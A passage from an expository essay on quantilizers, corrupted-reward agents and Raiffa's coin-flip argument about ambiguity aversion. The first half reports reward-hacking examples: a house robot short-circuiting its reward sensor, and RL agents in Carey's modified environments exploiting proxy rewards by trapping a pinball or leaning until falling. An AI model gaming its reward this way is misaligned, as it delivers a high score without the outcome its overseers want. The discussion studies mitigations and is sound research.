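Carey also considered hidden losses of at most L per action, with no limit on hidden benefits. Maximizing then guarantees the top score minus L, and imitation guarantees the average score under D minus k. Carey's proof shows that the adversary can hold any strategy down to a weighted average of these two figures, so a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 can't guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. His theorem as stated is too strong, because it claims that no strategy can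 guarantee more than either figure, while the better of the two strategies guarantees more than the lower figure.

| Hidden effects allowed in the ten-action problem | Best strategy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Costs only | Draw from the top three | 7.33 |
| Costs, and benefits of up to 1 | Draw from the top five or six | 6 |
| Costs of up to 3, and unlimited benefits | Always take action 10 | 7 |
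| Unlimited costs and benefits | Imitate D | 5 |

In the third case, a draw from the top three would guarantee only 6, because the adversary could put a loss of 3 on each of them and offset those losses with benefits elsewhere. If the adversary could not add benefits and each loss was still capped at 3, the same draw would again guarantee 7.33. So a limit on the size of a loss does not by itself make maximizing the better strategy.

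Given these results, the assumption about benefits matters as much as the budget. It seems reasonable for a narrow task where the designer has scored every possible benefit of an action but may have forgotten some harms. It is harder to accept for ordinary human behaviour, which has many good and bad side effects. The second limitation MIRI lists is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If large harms and large benefits roughly cancel under D, a quantilizer could multiply the harms by up to 1/q and lose the benefits.

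### Other limits on the adversary

A quantilizer gives the same relative weight to every action above its cutoff, however much better one is than another. It does this because the budget limits average cost, which lets the adversary concentrate the whole budget on one action without penalty, so the agent must protect its best actions equally.

Suppose the limit applies to squared cost instead, so that Σ D(a) · c(a)² is at most B. Concentrating the cost is now expensive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can take at most

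√B · √(Σ S(a)²/D(a))

from the agent's expected utility. The sum under the second root equals 1 + χ²(S‖D), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far S departs from D. This penalty depends on all the ratios S(a)/D(a), and not just the highest one. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

D(a) · max(U(a) − t, 0),

where the threshold t is set so that cutting every higher-scoring action down to t would use exactly the squared budget. This t is also the guarantee.

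With the same ten actions and B = 1.4, the threshold is 7. The agent takes actions 10, 9 and 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which guarantees 7. Choosing evenly among the three would guarantee 6.84, and always taking action 10 would guarantee 6.26. The adversary does best by assigning these actions costs of 3, 2 and 1, which again makes them equally good. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies how to choose among answers sampled from a language model. It uses a rule of the same form, multiplying an answer's probability under the reference model by the amount by which its estimated reward exceeds a threshold.

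*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) gives the general principle that each penalty for departing from a reference distribution corresponds to an adversary with its own set of permitted changes to the losses. The strength of the penalty sets how large these changes can be. Quantilization is therefore the best reply for one particular state of knowledge about hidden costs, and a designer with different knowledge should randomize differently.

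Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the adversary choose any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy. They hold the mean and variance of the true reward under that policy fixed. In standardized units, the worst case for a policy with average proxy reward P is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

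where χ² compares how often the policy and the reference policy visit each combination of state and action. Hidden effects can be positive here, and yet strategies other than imitation keep a guarantee, because the fixed variance stops the adversary from pairing an enormous loss with an enormous benefit. The guarantee still fails if the agent does something the reference policy never does.

### Randomizing when rewards are corrupt

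*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from rewards they may observe wrongly. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so an agent that maximizes observed reward would stay there.

In their simplest setting there are n states, of which at most m are corrupt. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. They also assume that good states are common, in the sense that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ) · n states qualify and at most m of them are corrupt, so the expected true reward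 is at least

δ · [1 − m/((1 − δ) · n)].

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n). At this threshold, the agent's average regret, meaning its shortfall against an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues showed that agents that maximize observed reward, or expected true reward under their beliefs, can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

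The reasoning is much like Taylor's. A corrupt state hides a loss of at most 1, so limiting the number of corrupt states limits the average hidden loss when a state is drawn uniformly at random. Everitt and colleagues compare randomizing to shuffling a list before running the sorting algorithm Quicksort. Quicksort sorts n items in time proportional to n log n on average, but n² on unlucky inputs. Shuffling first protects it from someone who supplies an unlucky order on purpose, or from a source that happens to produce one often. Shuffling adds nothing if the list is already in random order, and they say randomizing would likewise achieve nothing if the environment placed corrupt states at random.

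It also matters whether an agent randomizes over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that sometimes takes a random action will usually end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilizing agent instead picks between the two states with equal probability. Drawing at random from high-scoring plans can fail in the same way as taking random actions, because many plans may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

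They illustrated this with a gridworld, in which an agent moves between 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, a standard learning agent (Q-learning) earned a true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With one goal tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

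An even draw among the tiles with high observed rewards would give 0.72 with four goal tiles and 0.45 with one, so the four-tile results are about what the theory predicts and the one-tile results are worse. Results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in the four-tile case, as expected when the agent commits to one tile and earns either 0.9 or nothing there. The experiment mostly confirms the arithmetic in a setting built to match it.

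### Carey's three environments

Carey's experiments were a harder test, because the agents learned from human demonstrations and only one of the tasks satisfied the conditions of Taylor's theorem. He modified three standard environments so that the proxy reward differed from the true one.

In Mountain Car-RR, a car sits between two hills and should reach a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

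In each environment, Carey compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy, an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, and quantilizers that imitated only the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. Mountain Car had 901 demonstrations, Hopper had 3,835 and Video Pinball had 380.

The reinforcement learners got high proxy rewards and low true rewards in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

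Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks. This overstates the results, given the comparison with imitation. Video Pinball was the only task where the hidden effect could never be positive, and therefore the only one where a quantilizer had a guarantee, but it was not the task where quantilizers did best. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample from D and learns an approximation of the distribution it is supposed to draw from. The approximation gets worse as q shrinks because it is learned from fewer demonstrations, and a tenth of the pinball demonstrations is only 38 games.

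More recently, Liu and colleagues tested a related method, training agents in five environments against the worst reward with a given correlation to the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method, which also penalizes departures from a reference policy but optimizes a single fixed proxy. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The averages are more informative than the worst-case result, which is partly to be expected because the agents were trained to do well in the worst case. The experiments did not test the quantilizer's rule of drawing evenly from everything above a cutoff.

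### Whether to assume an adversary

Nobody chooses the hidden costs of a stock-trading system in order to hurt it. If costs are unrelated to proxy scores, every action in the ten-action problem has the same expected hidden cost of 0.5. Always taking action 10 is then worth 9.5, and the draw from the top three is worth 8.5, so randomizing to guard against an adversary lowers the agent's expected value by 1.

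The usual reply is that, as in the game against nature, the guarantee holds even without a real adversary, because it covers every cost function within the budget. According to the comment on *Explained Simply*, Taylor's theorem shows that if one knows nothing about the true cost except that the base policy has a bounded expected loss, one can't do better than quantilize. "Better" has to mean a better guarantee here, because the maximizer does better under many of the cost functions. The theorem therefore gives no more reason than the urn game did to choose by the guarantee.

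A stronger reply is that hidden costs tend to be concentrated among the actions the agent favours. An action can have a high proxy score because it is good or because the score misses what is wrong with it, and a search for the highest score finds both kinds. Everitt and colleagues note that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly those the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from its experiments that such failures are a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models, rather than an artifact of particular training choices. In the urn problem, there was no comparable reason to expect the contents to be bad for whichever colour the agent picked.

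This makes the adversary a better model than random costs, but it doesn't show that we should prepare for the worst case. If a designer knows that high scores are suspicious, an agent can include that knowledge in its beliefs and maximize expected utility. The *AISC team report*, from a research group that studied alternatives to full optimization, says that maximizing is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method lowers the estimated reward of answers that look atypical and then picks the answer with the highest adjusted estimate, so it doesn't need to randomize the final choice.

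Suppose the agent in the ten-action problem thinks that with probability p all 5 units of cost are on action 10, and that otherwise every action has a cost of 0.5. Action 10 is then worth 9.5 − 4.5p and action 9 is worth 8.5 + 0.5p, so the agent should take action 10 if p is below 0.2 and action 9 if p is above 0.2. The random draw from the top three actions is worth 8.5 − 1.17p, which is never better than action 9, so an agent with these beliefs gains nothing by randomizing.

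But if the 5 units are on action 9, an agent that picked it gets 4. The AISC team also found that an agent's choice can be very sensitive to how its prior is specified. A designer who can defend a particular distribution of hidden costs should therefore use it and let the agent maximize expected utility. Quantilizing makes sense for a designer who can defend the budget k but no distribution of costs within it, and who would rather give up some expected utility than depend on a guess.

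## Raiffa's objection and how far it reaches

Howard Raiffa introduced the coin flip as an objection to ambiguity aversion in his 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article. He argued that anyone who may bet on either colour from the unknown urn can choose the colour by flipping a fair coin, and so has no reason to pay extra for the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

Raiffa also tried the argument on his students at Harvard. Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral dissertation, relates that most of them first offered far more to bet on a colour of their choice from the known urn than from the unknown one ($35 against $5, for example). Raiffa then told them about the coin, and by his account they eventually offered the same for both.

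### One table, two readings

Let the agent bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails.

| | The ball is red | The ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: bet on red | Wins | Loses |
| Tails: bet on black | Loses | Wins |

Raiffa asked his audience to imagine that someone has already drawn the ball but kept it hidden, and he read the table by columns. The agent wins on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black, so it has an even chance of winning whichever color was drawn.

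The rows look worse because each one leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet. After heads, the agent holds a bet on red from an urn whose contents it doesn't know, and after tails, a bet on black from the same urn.

The two readings conflict when the urn has 40 to 60 red balls and the agent can also take the 0.49 ticket. The toss is better than the ticket in every column, at 0.5 against 0.49 for either colour of ball. For an MEU agent, the ticket is better than the toss in every row, at 0.49 against 0.40 for either side of the coin. Someone who thinks either result is enough to make an option better overall would have to prefer the toss to the ticket and the ticket to the toss. An expected-utility maximizer avoids this conflict because it always prefers at least one of the two bets to the ticket.

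The statistician John Pratt put a version of this inconsistency to Ellsberg privately. His urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls of one type, and 100 balls of another type that are red or black in unknown proportion. The agent tosses a fair coin, then chooses a type and bets on drawing a red ball of that type after heads, or a black one after tails. Ellsberg's preferences favour the type with known numbers whichever way the coin lands. Yet a plan of always betting on the unknown type and a plan of always betting on the known type both win with probability ¼. Pratt thought it unreasonable to prefer either plan, and equally unreasonable to adopt a plan that one will regret as soon as the coin lands.

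### Two conclusions that need different premises

The argument can support a modest conclusion, that an ambiguity-averse agent with a coin should not pay for known odds that the coin already provides. This requires that

- the agent is free to take either bet,
- it trusts the coin's odds and regards the coin as independent of the ball,
- it values the toss column by column, and
- it will make whichever bet the coin selects.

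An agent can accept all of this and remain ambiguity averse. Ellsberg did, and showed that his blended rule gives the same result. Suppose that $100 has a utility of 10, $40 a utility of 5 and $0 a utility of 0. The agent's best estimate of the chance of red is ½, its confidence in that estimate is ½, and its priors run from ¼ to ¾. A $100 bet on red is then worth ½ · 5 + ½ · 2.5 = 3.75, and so is a bet on black. A coin toss to choose between them is worth 5 under every prior, so the agent would pay $40 for it, as it would for a bet on the known urn, but less than $40 for either of the bets that the coin might select.

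A much stronger conclusion is that ambiguity aversion is irrational, so that it is a mistake to value a bet on red, offered by itself, below a bet on the known urn. That conclusion needs a premise linking the value of the toss to the values of the bets in it. The independence axiom would be enough, since it makes the bet on red exactly as good as the toss, and therefore as good as a bet at known even odds. But MEU agents reject that axiom because of cases like this one, so using it against them assumes what Raiffa would have to prove.

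The row reading supports an argument for the independence axiom from two principles that seem harmless. The first is that a coin carries no information about the urn, so seeing it land should not change how the agent ranks bets on the urn. The second is *dynamic consistency*, which means still preferring, after learning something, the plan that was best beforehand. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, proved that an agent with ambiguity-averse preferences that satisfies both principles must also satisfy the independence axiom.

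The urn with 40 to 60 red balls shows why. The MEU agent's best plan is to toss the coin. If the coin selects red, dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer the bet on red to the ticket. But it ranked the ticket above that bet before the toss, and if the toss gives no information about the urn, it should still do so. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore has to give up one of the two principles. Raiffa's argument establishes this loss, but showing that the loss is too great requires a further argument about how well the agent can do without one of the principles.

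Even the modest conclusion is open to dispute, because an agent may not value the toss column by column. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, regards both readings of the table as legitimate, and thinks the row reading makes more sense if the draw comes after the toss. In his model, the agent gives weight δ to the column reading and 1 − δ to the row reading. With V for the lowest expected utility over the priors, a mixture that selects act f with probability ρ(f) is worth

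δ · V(mixture taken state by state) + (1 − δ) · Σ ρ(f) · V(f).

In the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, the fair toss is then worth 0.5δ + 0.4(1 − δ), or 0.4 + 0.1δ. The agent prefers it to the 0.49 ticket only if δ is above 0.9. At δ = 1 the agent is the MEU agent of Raiffa's argument, and at δ = 0 the agent gains nothing from the coin.

In the model, the amount the agent would give up for known even odds also depends on who picks the colour. If the experimenter picks it, the agent values its bet at 0.4 and would give up 0.1. If the agent picks it, the amount falls to 0.1(1 − δ), which is zero when δ = 1. Saito points out another gap in Raiffa's argument, which is that the agent might not be able to commit to the coin's result.

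### What Ellsberg and Fellner replied

Ellsberg replied to Raiffa that his own subjects had not been free to choose a colour. He conjectured that students who had just raised their offers when given that choice might go back to about $5 if Raiffa offered them only a bet on red, which Raiffa had not tried. An MEU agent would certainly lower its offer, because it could not hedge without the bet on black.

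Ellsberg also agreed with Pratt that the two plans were equivalent, but he denied that he would regret choosing the ambiguous one. After heads, he said, he would not pay anything to exchange his bet on the unknown type for one on the known type. He would pay if someone offered him those two bets and he did not know how the offer had come about. But when a known lottery had selected the bet, he felt that his probabilities of winning and losing were definite. He added that suspicion was not the reason, and that he would feel the same if he were sure that the person offering the bets had no stake in the result.

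He listed other cases in which a bet on an unknown colour would be as good to him as a bet on a known one. The experimenter might have tossed a coin to decide which colour to offer, filled the urn by random draws from a large population with equal numbers of each colour, or chosen the number of red balls at random from 0 to 100. In each case he would give long odds on his average winnings over many such bets. For the lottery in Pratt's example, he would bet heavily that he would win very nearly 25% of the time. He would not give long odds on any particular average for a series of plain bets on red.

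This position is consistent, but the long-run evidence supports less than Ellsberg needed. If the experimenter fills the urns at random, bets on red win at a predictable rate. If only the coin is random, the win rate is predictable only over the whole series of tosses. The trials in which the coin landed heads are all bets on red from urns of unknown composition, and nobody could predict how many of them would win. So when Ellsberg keeps his bet after heads, he values it partly for the bet on black that he would have had if the coin had landed tails. In Bade's terms, he is dynamically consistent and lets the coin change his ranking of bets on the urn.

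The economist William Fellner defended a position close to Ellsberg's in 1961. He held that when people regard a probability judgement as shaky, they may decide using "slanted" weights, which differ from the probabilities they would otherwise assign. In *Slanted Subjective Probabilities and Randomization*, Fellner (1963) replied to Raiffa and another critic, K. R. W. Brewer, and treated symmetrical bets separately from bets with essential asymmetries. He had written to Savage in 1962 that, contrary to Raiffa's experience, many very intelligent subjects kept their preference after an impartial presentation of both sides.

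Raiffa's modest conclusion holds only where the available bets hedge each other well enough, and unequal prizes can prevent this. If the prize for black has a utility of only 0.6, no coin toss improves on the bet on red in the urn with 40 to 60 red balls. An MEU agent would still give up almost 0.1 in utility to replace that bet with a known even chance of the full prize, and having a coin and a free choice of colour does not reduce that amount.

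### The complete class theorem

No expected-utility maximizer would choose the ticket in the urn example, and a mixture of the other two options beats it for either colour of ball. A theorem in statistics shows that each of these facts implies the other.

A Bayes solution is a decision procedure that minimizes expected loss under some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under weak conditions, for any decision procedure there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well whatever the truth is, so a statistician loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions.

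Pearce's lemma is a closely related result in game theory. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some mixed strategy of the opponent if and only if no mixed strategy strictly dominates it, meaning that none does better against everything the opponent might do. If the opponent is nature, then for every choice that is not best under any prior, there is a mixture that does strictly better in every state.

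In the urn example, each option can be written as a pair of numbers, its utility if the ball is red and its utility if the ball is black. The bet on red is (1, 0), the bet on black is (0, 1) and the ticket is (0.49, 0.49). By mixing these three, the agent can reach every point of the triangle between them, including the fair toss at (0.5, 0.5). No point in the triangle is better than the toss for both colours, so a straight line separates the triangle from all the points that are. On this line the two numbers add up to 1. The line gives equal weight to both colours, and those weights are a prior under which the toss is a best choice. The ticket lies strictly below the line, and no prior makes it best.

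In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) applied this to ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty. An agent that follows Wald's approach may have preferences among acts that fit no single prior, but it always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under one. This is true even of Wald's minimax rule. As Saito summarizes the conditions, the agent must be able to randomize in its head and commit to the outcome, and must believe that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity.

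Bade extended the result to agents that receive signals before they act. Her Theorem 3 states that any optimal choice of a dynamically consistent agent is also an optimal choice for some expected-utility maximizer who faces the same problem with the same utilities. The proof follows the same steps as the urn example:

1. Write each plan as a list of utilities, one for each combination of a signal and an event that affects the payoff.
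2. Mixing plans averages their lists, so the set of achievable lists is convex.
3. A dynamically consistent agent will carry out whichever plan it ranks highest beforehand, so its choice is the best list in the whole set.
4. No achievable list beats that one in every state, since otherwise the agent would have preferred it.
5. A flat surface (a hyperplane) therefore separates the achievable lists from the lists that are better in every state. Its coefficients are never negative, and after rescaling to sum to 1 they are a prior under which the agent's choice is best.

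Step 4 uses monotonicity, and the proof assumes nothing else about the agent's attitude to ambiguity. The theorem therefore covers MEU and many less pessimistic rules, such as the smooth model, which applies an increasing function to the expected utility under each prior and then averages the results. Bade also concludes that, in games, any mixed-strategy equilibrium among dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse players is also an equilibrium among players who each have a single prior.

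Raiffa's objection depends more on dynamic consistency than on the geometry. Bade contrasts a dynamically consistent agent with one whose ranking of bets on the urn stays the same after the coin lands. The second agent can foresee that it won't make the bet the coin selects, so it takes the ticket, which again reveals its ambiguity aversion.

### A market in which the agent needs no coin

These results may matter in practice even though people seldom settle decisions by tossing coins. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) describes an ordinary setting where they apply without the agent having to toss one.

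An asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader may buy or sell up to one unit at the market price. If the trader assigns a single probability β to the asset being worth 1, its expected value is 2β − 1, so the trader buys at prices below this and sells at prices above it. An MEU trader whose probabilities run from ¼ to ¾ buys only at prices up to −0.5, sells only at prices of 0.5 or more, and does not trade in between. Economists have used this range of inaction to explain why so many people stay out of the stock market.

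Now suppose the trader has to place limit orders before knowing the price. These orders specify how much to buy or sell at each possible price. For simplicity, let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and let it carry no information about the asset's value.

| Order | Expected profit if the asset is worth 1 | Expected profit if the asset is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy below −0.5, sell above 0.5, otherwise do nothing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
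| Buy below 0, sell above 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second order buys more than the cautious one at prices between −0.5 and 0, and sells more, by an equal expected amount, at prices between 0 and 0.5. The extra purchases and sales cancel out as bets on the asset's value, leaving the profit from buying low and selling high. An MEU trader therefore prefers the second order to the cautious one, even though the cautious one copies the trader's own behaviour at known prices. An expected-utility maximizer who thinks the two values equally likely would also choose the second order. The unknown price acts as the coin, since it decides which side of the bet the trader takes.

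Greinecker and Kuzmics proved that this does not depend on the details of the example. It still holds if traders are risk-averse and prices are informative and themselves ambiguous. If a limit order is not best under any prior, another single order strictly dominates it, without any randomizing. For models with a set of priors, they also showed that the prior that explains the trader's choice is either in the set or an average of its members, so the explanation does not rely on extreme beliefs.

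The proof excludes models such as Saito's, which Greinecker and Kuzmics say lack normative appeal because they violate monotonicity. It also assumes that the trader judges the whole order before seeing the price. A trader who waits for the price and then applies MEU will still not trade at prices between −0.5 and 0.5. How much the result explains about real markets therefore depends on when people decide, and many small investors probably look at the price first.

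### What the agent's choices still reveal

These theorems rule out the complaint that no sensible belief would support the choice of an agent that mixes. No expected-utility maximizer does better than that agent for both colours of ball. A maximizer that bets on red does better than the toss if the ball is red, but worse if it is black.

In the urn example, we derive the prior of ½ from the agent's choice, so it doesn't show that the agent has a single prior. An expected-utility maximizer starts with a prior and works out its choice from that.

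The prior that fits the agent's choice can also change with the options. The MEU agent's mixture fits only a prior of ½ when the prizes are equal, and only a prior of 4/9 when the prize for black has a utility of 0.8, so no single prior can explain the agent's mixtures in both problems.

This detection works only if the agent handles the two problems separately. Suppose that both bets are on the same ball, that their utilities add up, and that the agent plans for them together. It can then bet on black where the prizes are equal and on red where they are not, which gives a total utility of exactly 1 whichever ball comes out. Two separate tosses would guarantee only about 0.94. The combined plan needs no coin, and an expected-utility maximizer would choose it if it put the chance of red anywhere between 4/9 and ½. So the equivalence holds for an agent's whole plan, but an observer can detect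 a departure from it if the agent makes one decision at a time.

A more direct test is to ask how much utility an agent would give up to use a coin. Suppose an agent that has no other way to randomize may bet on red or black from the urn with 40 to 60 red balls. A coin raises an MEU agent's best worst-case value from 0.4 to 0.5, so it would give up as much as 0.1 of utility to use one. If the 0.49 ticket is also on offer, it would give up as much as 0.01. An expected-utility maximizer would give up nothing in either case. An MEU agent that gives up 0.01 for the toss has an expected utility of 0.49 whichever colour is drawn, the same as it would get from the ticket. Raiffa's criticism of choosing the ticket therefore has no force against an agent that would have to give up at least 0.01 to use a coin.

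## Whether the coin comes before or after the uncertain state

Raiffa's table doesn't show whether the agent tosses the coin before or after the ball is drawn. Tossing it before the uncertain state is settled is *ex ante randomization*, and tossing it afterwards is *ex post randomization*. The two orders give different trees for the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, where heads means a bet on red and tails means a bet on black.

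```
Ball first (ex post randomization)

  red ball    --- heads (1/2): win
              --- tails (1/2): lose
  black ball  --- heads (1/2): lose
              --- tails (1/2): win

Coin first (ex ante randomization)

  heads (1/2) --- red ball: win
              --- black ball: lose
  tails (1/2) --- red ball: lose
              --- black ball: win
```

An MEU agent values the ball-first tree, which follows the columns of Raiffa's table, at 0.5 and the coin-first tree, which follows the rows, at 0.4. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, concludes from a similar pair of trees that an early coin evens out the agent's expected payoffs before the toss but leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet after it.

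Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem mixes acts state by state, so it concerns the ball-first tree. To apply it to someone who flips a coin and then bets, we need a further assumption.

### Reversal of order

That assumption comes from a 1963 framework by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, which most work on ambiguity has adopted in some form. Under their reversal of order axiom, an agent is indifferent between tossing a coin before the state is settled and tossing it afterwards. Many later authors use a simplified framework that leaves out early coins. In *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that in this framework a bet that wins on heads and a bet that wins when the coin "matches" the ball (heads and red, or tails and black) are the same object, because both give an even chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. The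 agent therefore cannot prefer one to the other.

Under expected utility the axiom is harmless, because averaging over the coin and then over the states gives the same value as averaging in the other order. MEU adds a minimum, and a minimum does not change places with an average so freely. If the coin selects act f with probability ρ(f), the two values are:

- Ball first: min over p in C of Σ ρ(f) · E_p(f)
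- Coin first: Σ ρ(f) · [min over p in C of E_p(f)]

If the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn, the mixture's value is the average of the acts' own worst-case values. This is lower than its value when the ball is drawn first, unless a single prior is worst for every act. The order therefore matters exactly when mixing hedges. Assuming reversal of order means assuming that a coin tossed before the draw hedges as well as one tossed after it.

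Saito's example shows how strong the reversal-of-order axiom is. It compares two coins that the agent tosses before the draw. The first selects a bet on red or a bet on black, so it always leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet. The second awards the prize on heads and nothing on tails, so it never does. The axiom still makes the two coins equally good, because both give an even chance of winning for either colour of ball.

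Saito replaces reversal of order with a weaker "indifference axiom". It requires the agent to be indifferent between two early coins only if they are equally good both when compared state by state and when each act the coin might select is replaced with a sure thing of the same value. The two coins in the example are equally good on the first comparison, but on the second they are worth 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent may prefer the coin that ignores the ball. Saito also notes that if equality on either comparison were enough, his other axioms would imply expected utility. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore has to favour one comparison or compromise between them.

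### How much an early coin is worth

Saito's compromise is a parameter δ that makes the early toss worth 0.4 + 0.1δ. In the 2011 model δ can be negative, in which case the agent values the toss below either bet and avoids it. In his later model δ lies between 0 and 1, and Saito derives it from choices among menus because an observer cannot see a person randomize in her head. Suppose the agent values the right to choose between the two bets as much as a sure utility of 0.45. A single bet is worth 0.4 and a perfect hedge 0.5, so the menu provides half of the possible gain and δ is 0.5.

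An observer who doesn't know δ could easily misread the agent's attitude to the urn. In Saito's model, an agent that can choose which colour to bet on will give up (1 − δ)/2 times the width of its set of priors to get known even odds. An agent with priors from 0.45 to 0.55 and a δ of 0 will give up 0.05, while one with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 and a δ of 0.75 will give up only 0.025. The first agent looks more averse to ambiguity, despite its narrower range of priors, because it is less confident that flipping a coin hedges against the ambiguity.

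Saito interprets δ as the agent's belief that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty, but the model doesn't explain where an intermediate belief would come from. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, offer an explanation. Their agent thinks that nature moves twice. Before the agent acts, nature picks a scenario, which is a set of priors. After the agent acts, nature picks one prior from that scenario. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, give the resulting formula for an early coin as

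min over scenarios M of Σ ρ(f) · [min over p in M of E_p(f)].

The outer minimum works like the ball-first formula and the inner one like the coin-first formula. For a concrete case, suppose the urn holds 90 balls when the agent tosses the coin, of which between 40 and 50 are red. The experimenter then adds ten more of unknown colours. If r of the first 90 are red, the final chance of red is between r/100 and (r + 10)/100. The toss is worth

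½ · r/100 + ½ · [1 − (r + 10)/100] = 0.45

for every r. Each bet alone is still worth 0.4, because the urn can end up with anything from 40 to 60 red balls. The coin protects the agent against the unknown contents of the first 90 balls, but not against the last ten. If all the balls were already in the urn, each scenario would be a single prior and the toss would be worth 0.5. If nature left the whole range open until after the toss, there would be one scenario and the toss would be worth 0.4.

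Akita and Nakamura note that Saito's formula is a special case of this one. For the urn, his δ corresponds to scenarios of width 0.2 · (1 − δ), so the example with ten late balls has a δ of 0.5. Since δ then depends on how much of the uncertainty the agent thinks is already settled, it is easier to judge.

In other models, an early coin has no hedging value. Kyoungwon Seo proposed one such model, second-order subjective expected utility, in 2009. As Saito describes it, Seo's agent satisfies the full independence axiom for early coins, so if the bets on red and black are equally good, an early coin between them is as good as either. Seo keeps the principle that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, so a late coin is still as good as a known even chance of winning.

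Monet and Vergopoulos build the coin-first order into the theory from the start. They represent beliefs about the ball with a capacity, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the weights of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1. A bet that pays only if an event happens is worth the event's weight times the utility of the prize. More complicated acts are valued by the Choquet integral, a kind of average taken with these weights. Schmeidler's older theory takes the ordinary average over the coin for each colour of ball, and then the Choquet integral over the colours. Monet and Vergopoulos reverse this:

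value of f = Σ P(c) · [Choquet integral of u(f(c, s)) over the colours s],

where the sum runs over the results c of the coin. With a weight of 0.4 on each colour and a $10 prize for a risk-neutral agent, the toss is worth $4, the same as a bet on red. Under Schmeidler's order it is worth $5.

The axiom responsible is a form of monotonicity, under which an option that is at least as good as another after each result of the coin must be at least as good overall. The Anscombe–Aumann framework has the same axiom with colours in place of coin results. Monet and Vergopoulos report that an agent who satisfies both axioms cannot be sensitive to ambiguity. This is the axiomatic version of the conflict between the rows and columns of Raiffa's table.

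They also offer a reason to distrust the toss. People usually think of the coin as determining whether the agent bets on red or black, and the ball's color equally determines whether the agent bets on heads or tails, since the agent wins on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black. Seen the second way, an ambiguous event mixes two options with known odds, and an agent that dislikes ambiguity might want to avoid that mixture.

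This difference would show up in prices. Monet and Vergopoulos's risk-neutral agent would buy a bet that pays $10 if the coin matches the ball only for less than $4, and would sell it only for more than $6. An agent with Schmeidler's order would buy it for anything less than $5 and sell it for anything more. Monet and Vergopoulos consider it an advantage that their order allows more ambiguity aversion. That seems a weak reason for anyone who doubts that the extra aversion is sensible, and they concede that their theory excludes an agent who likes to mix ambiguous bets. Their stronger argument is that many decision problems don't specify which uncertainty resolves first.

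### An agent that dislikes the early coin

Akita and Nakamura describe an agent who would even pay to avoid a coin flip that comes before the uncertain state. Suppose one bet pays $100 if the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, another pays $100 if the temperature in Beijing is at least 20°C, and the agent knows little about the weather in either city. With one bet, she has to think about one city. If a coin selects the bet, she has to think about both, and she still ends up with an ambiguous bet.

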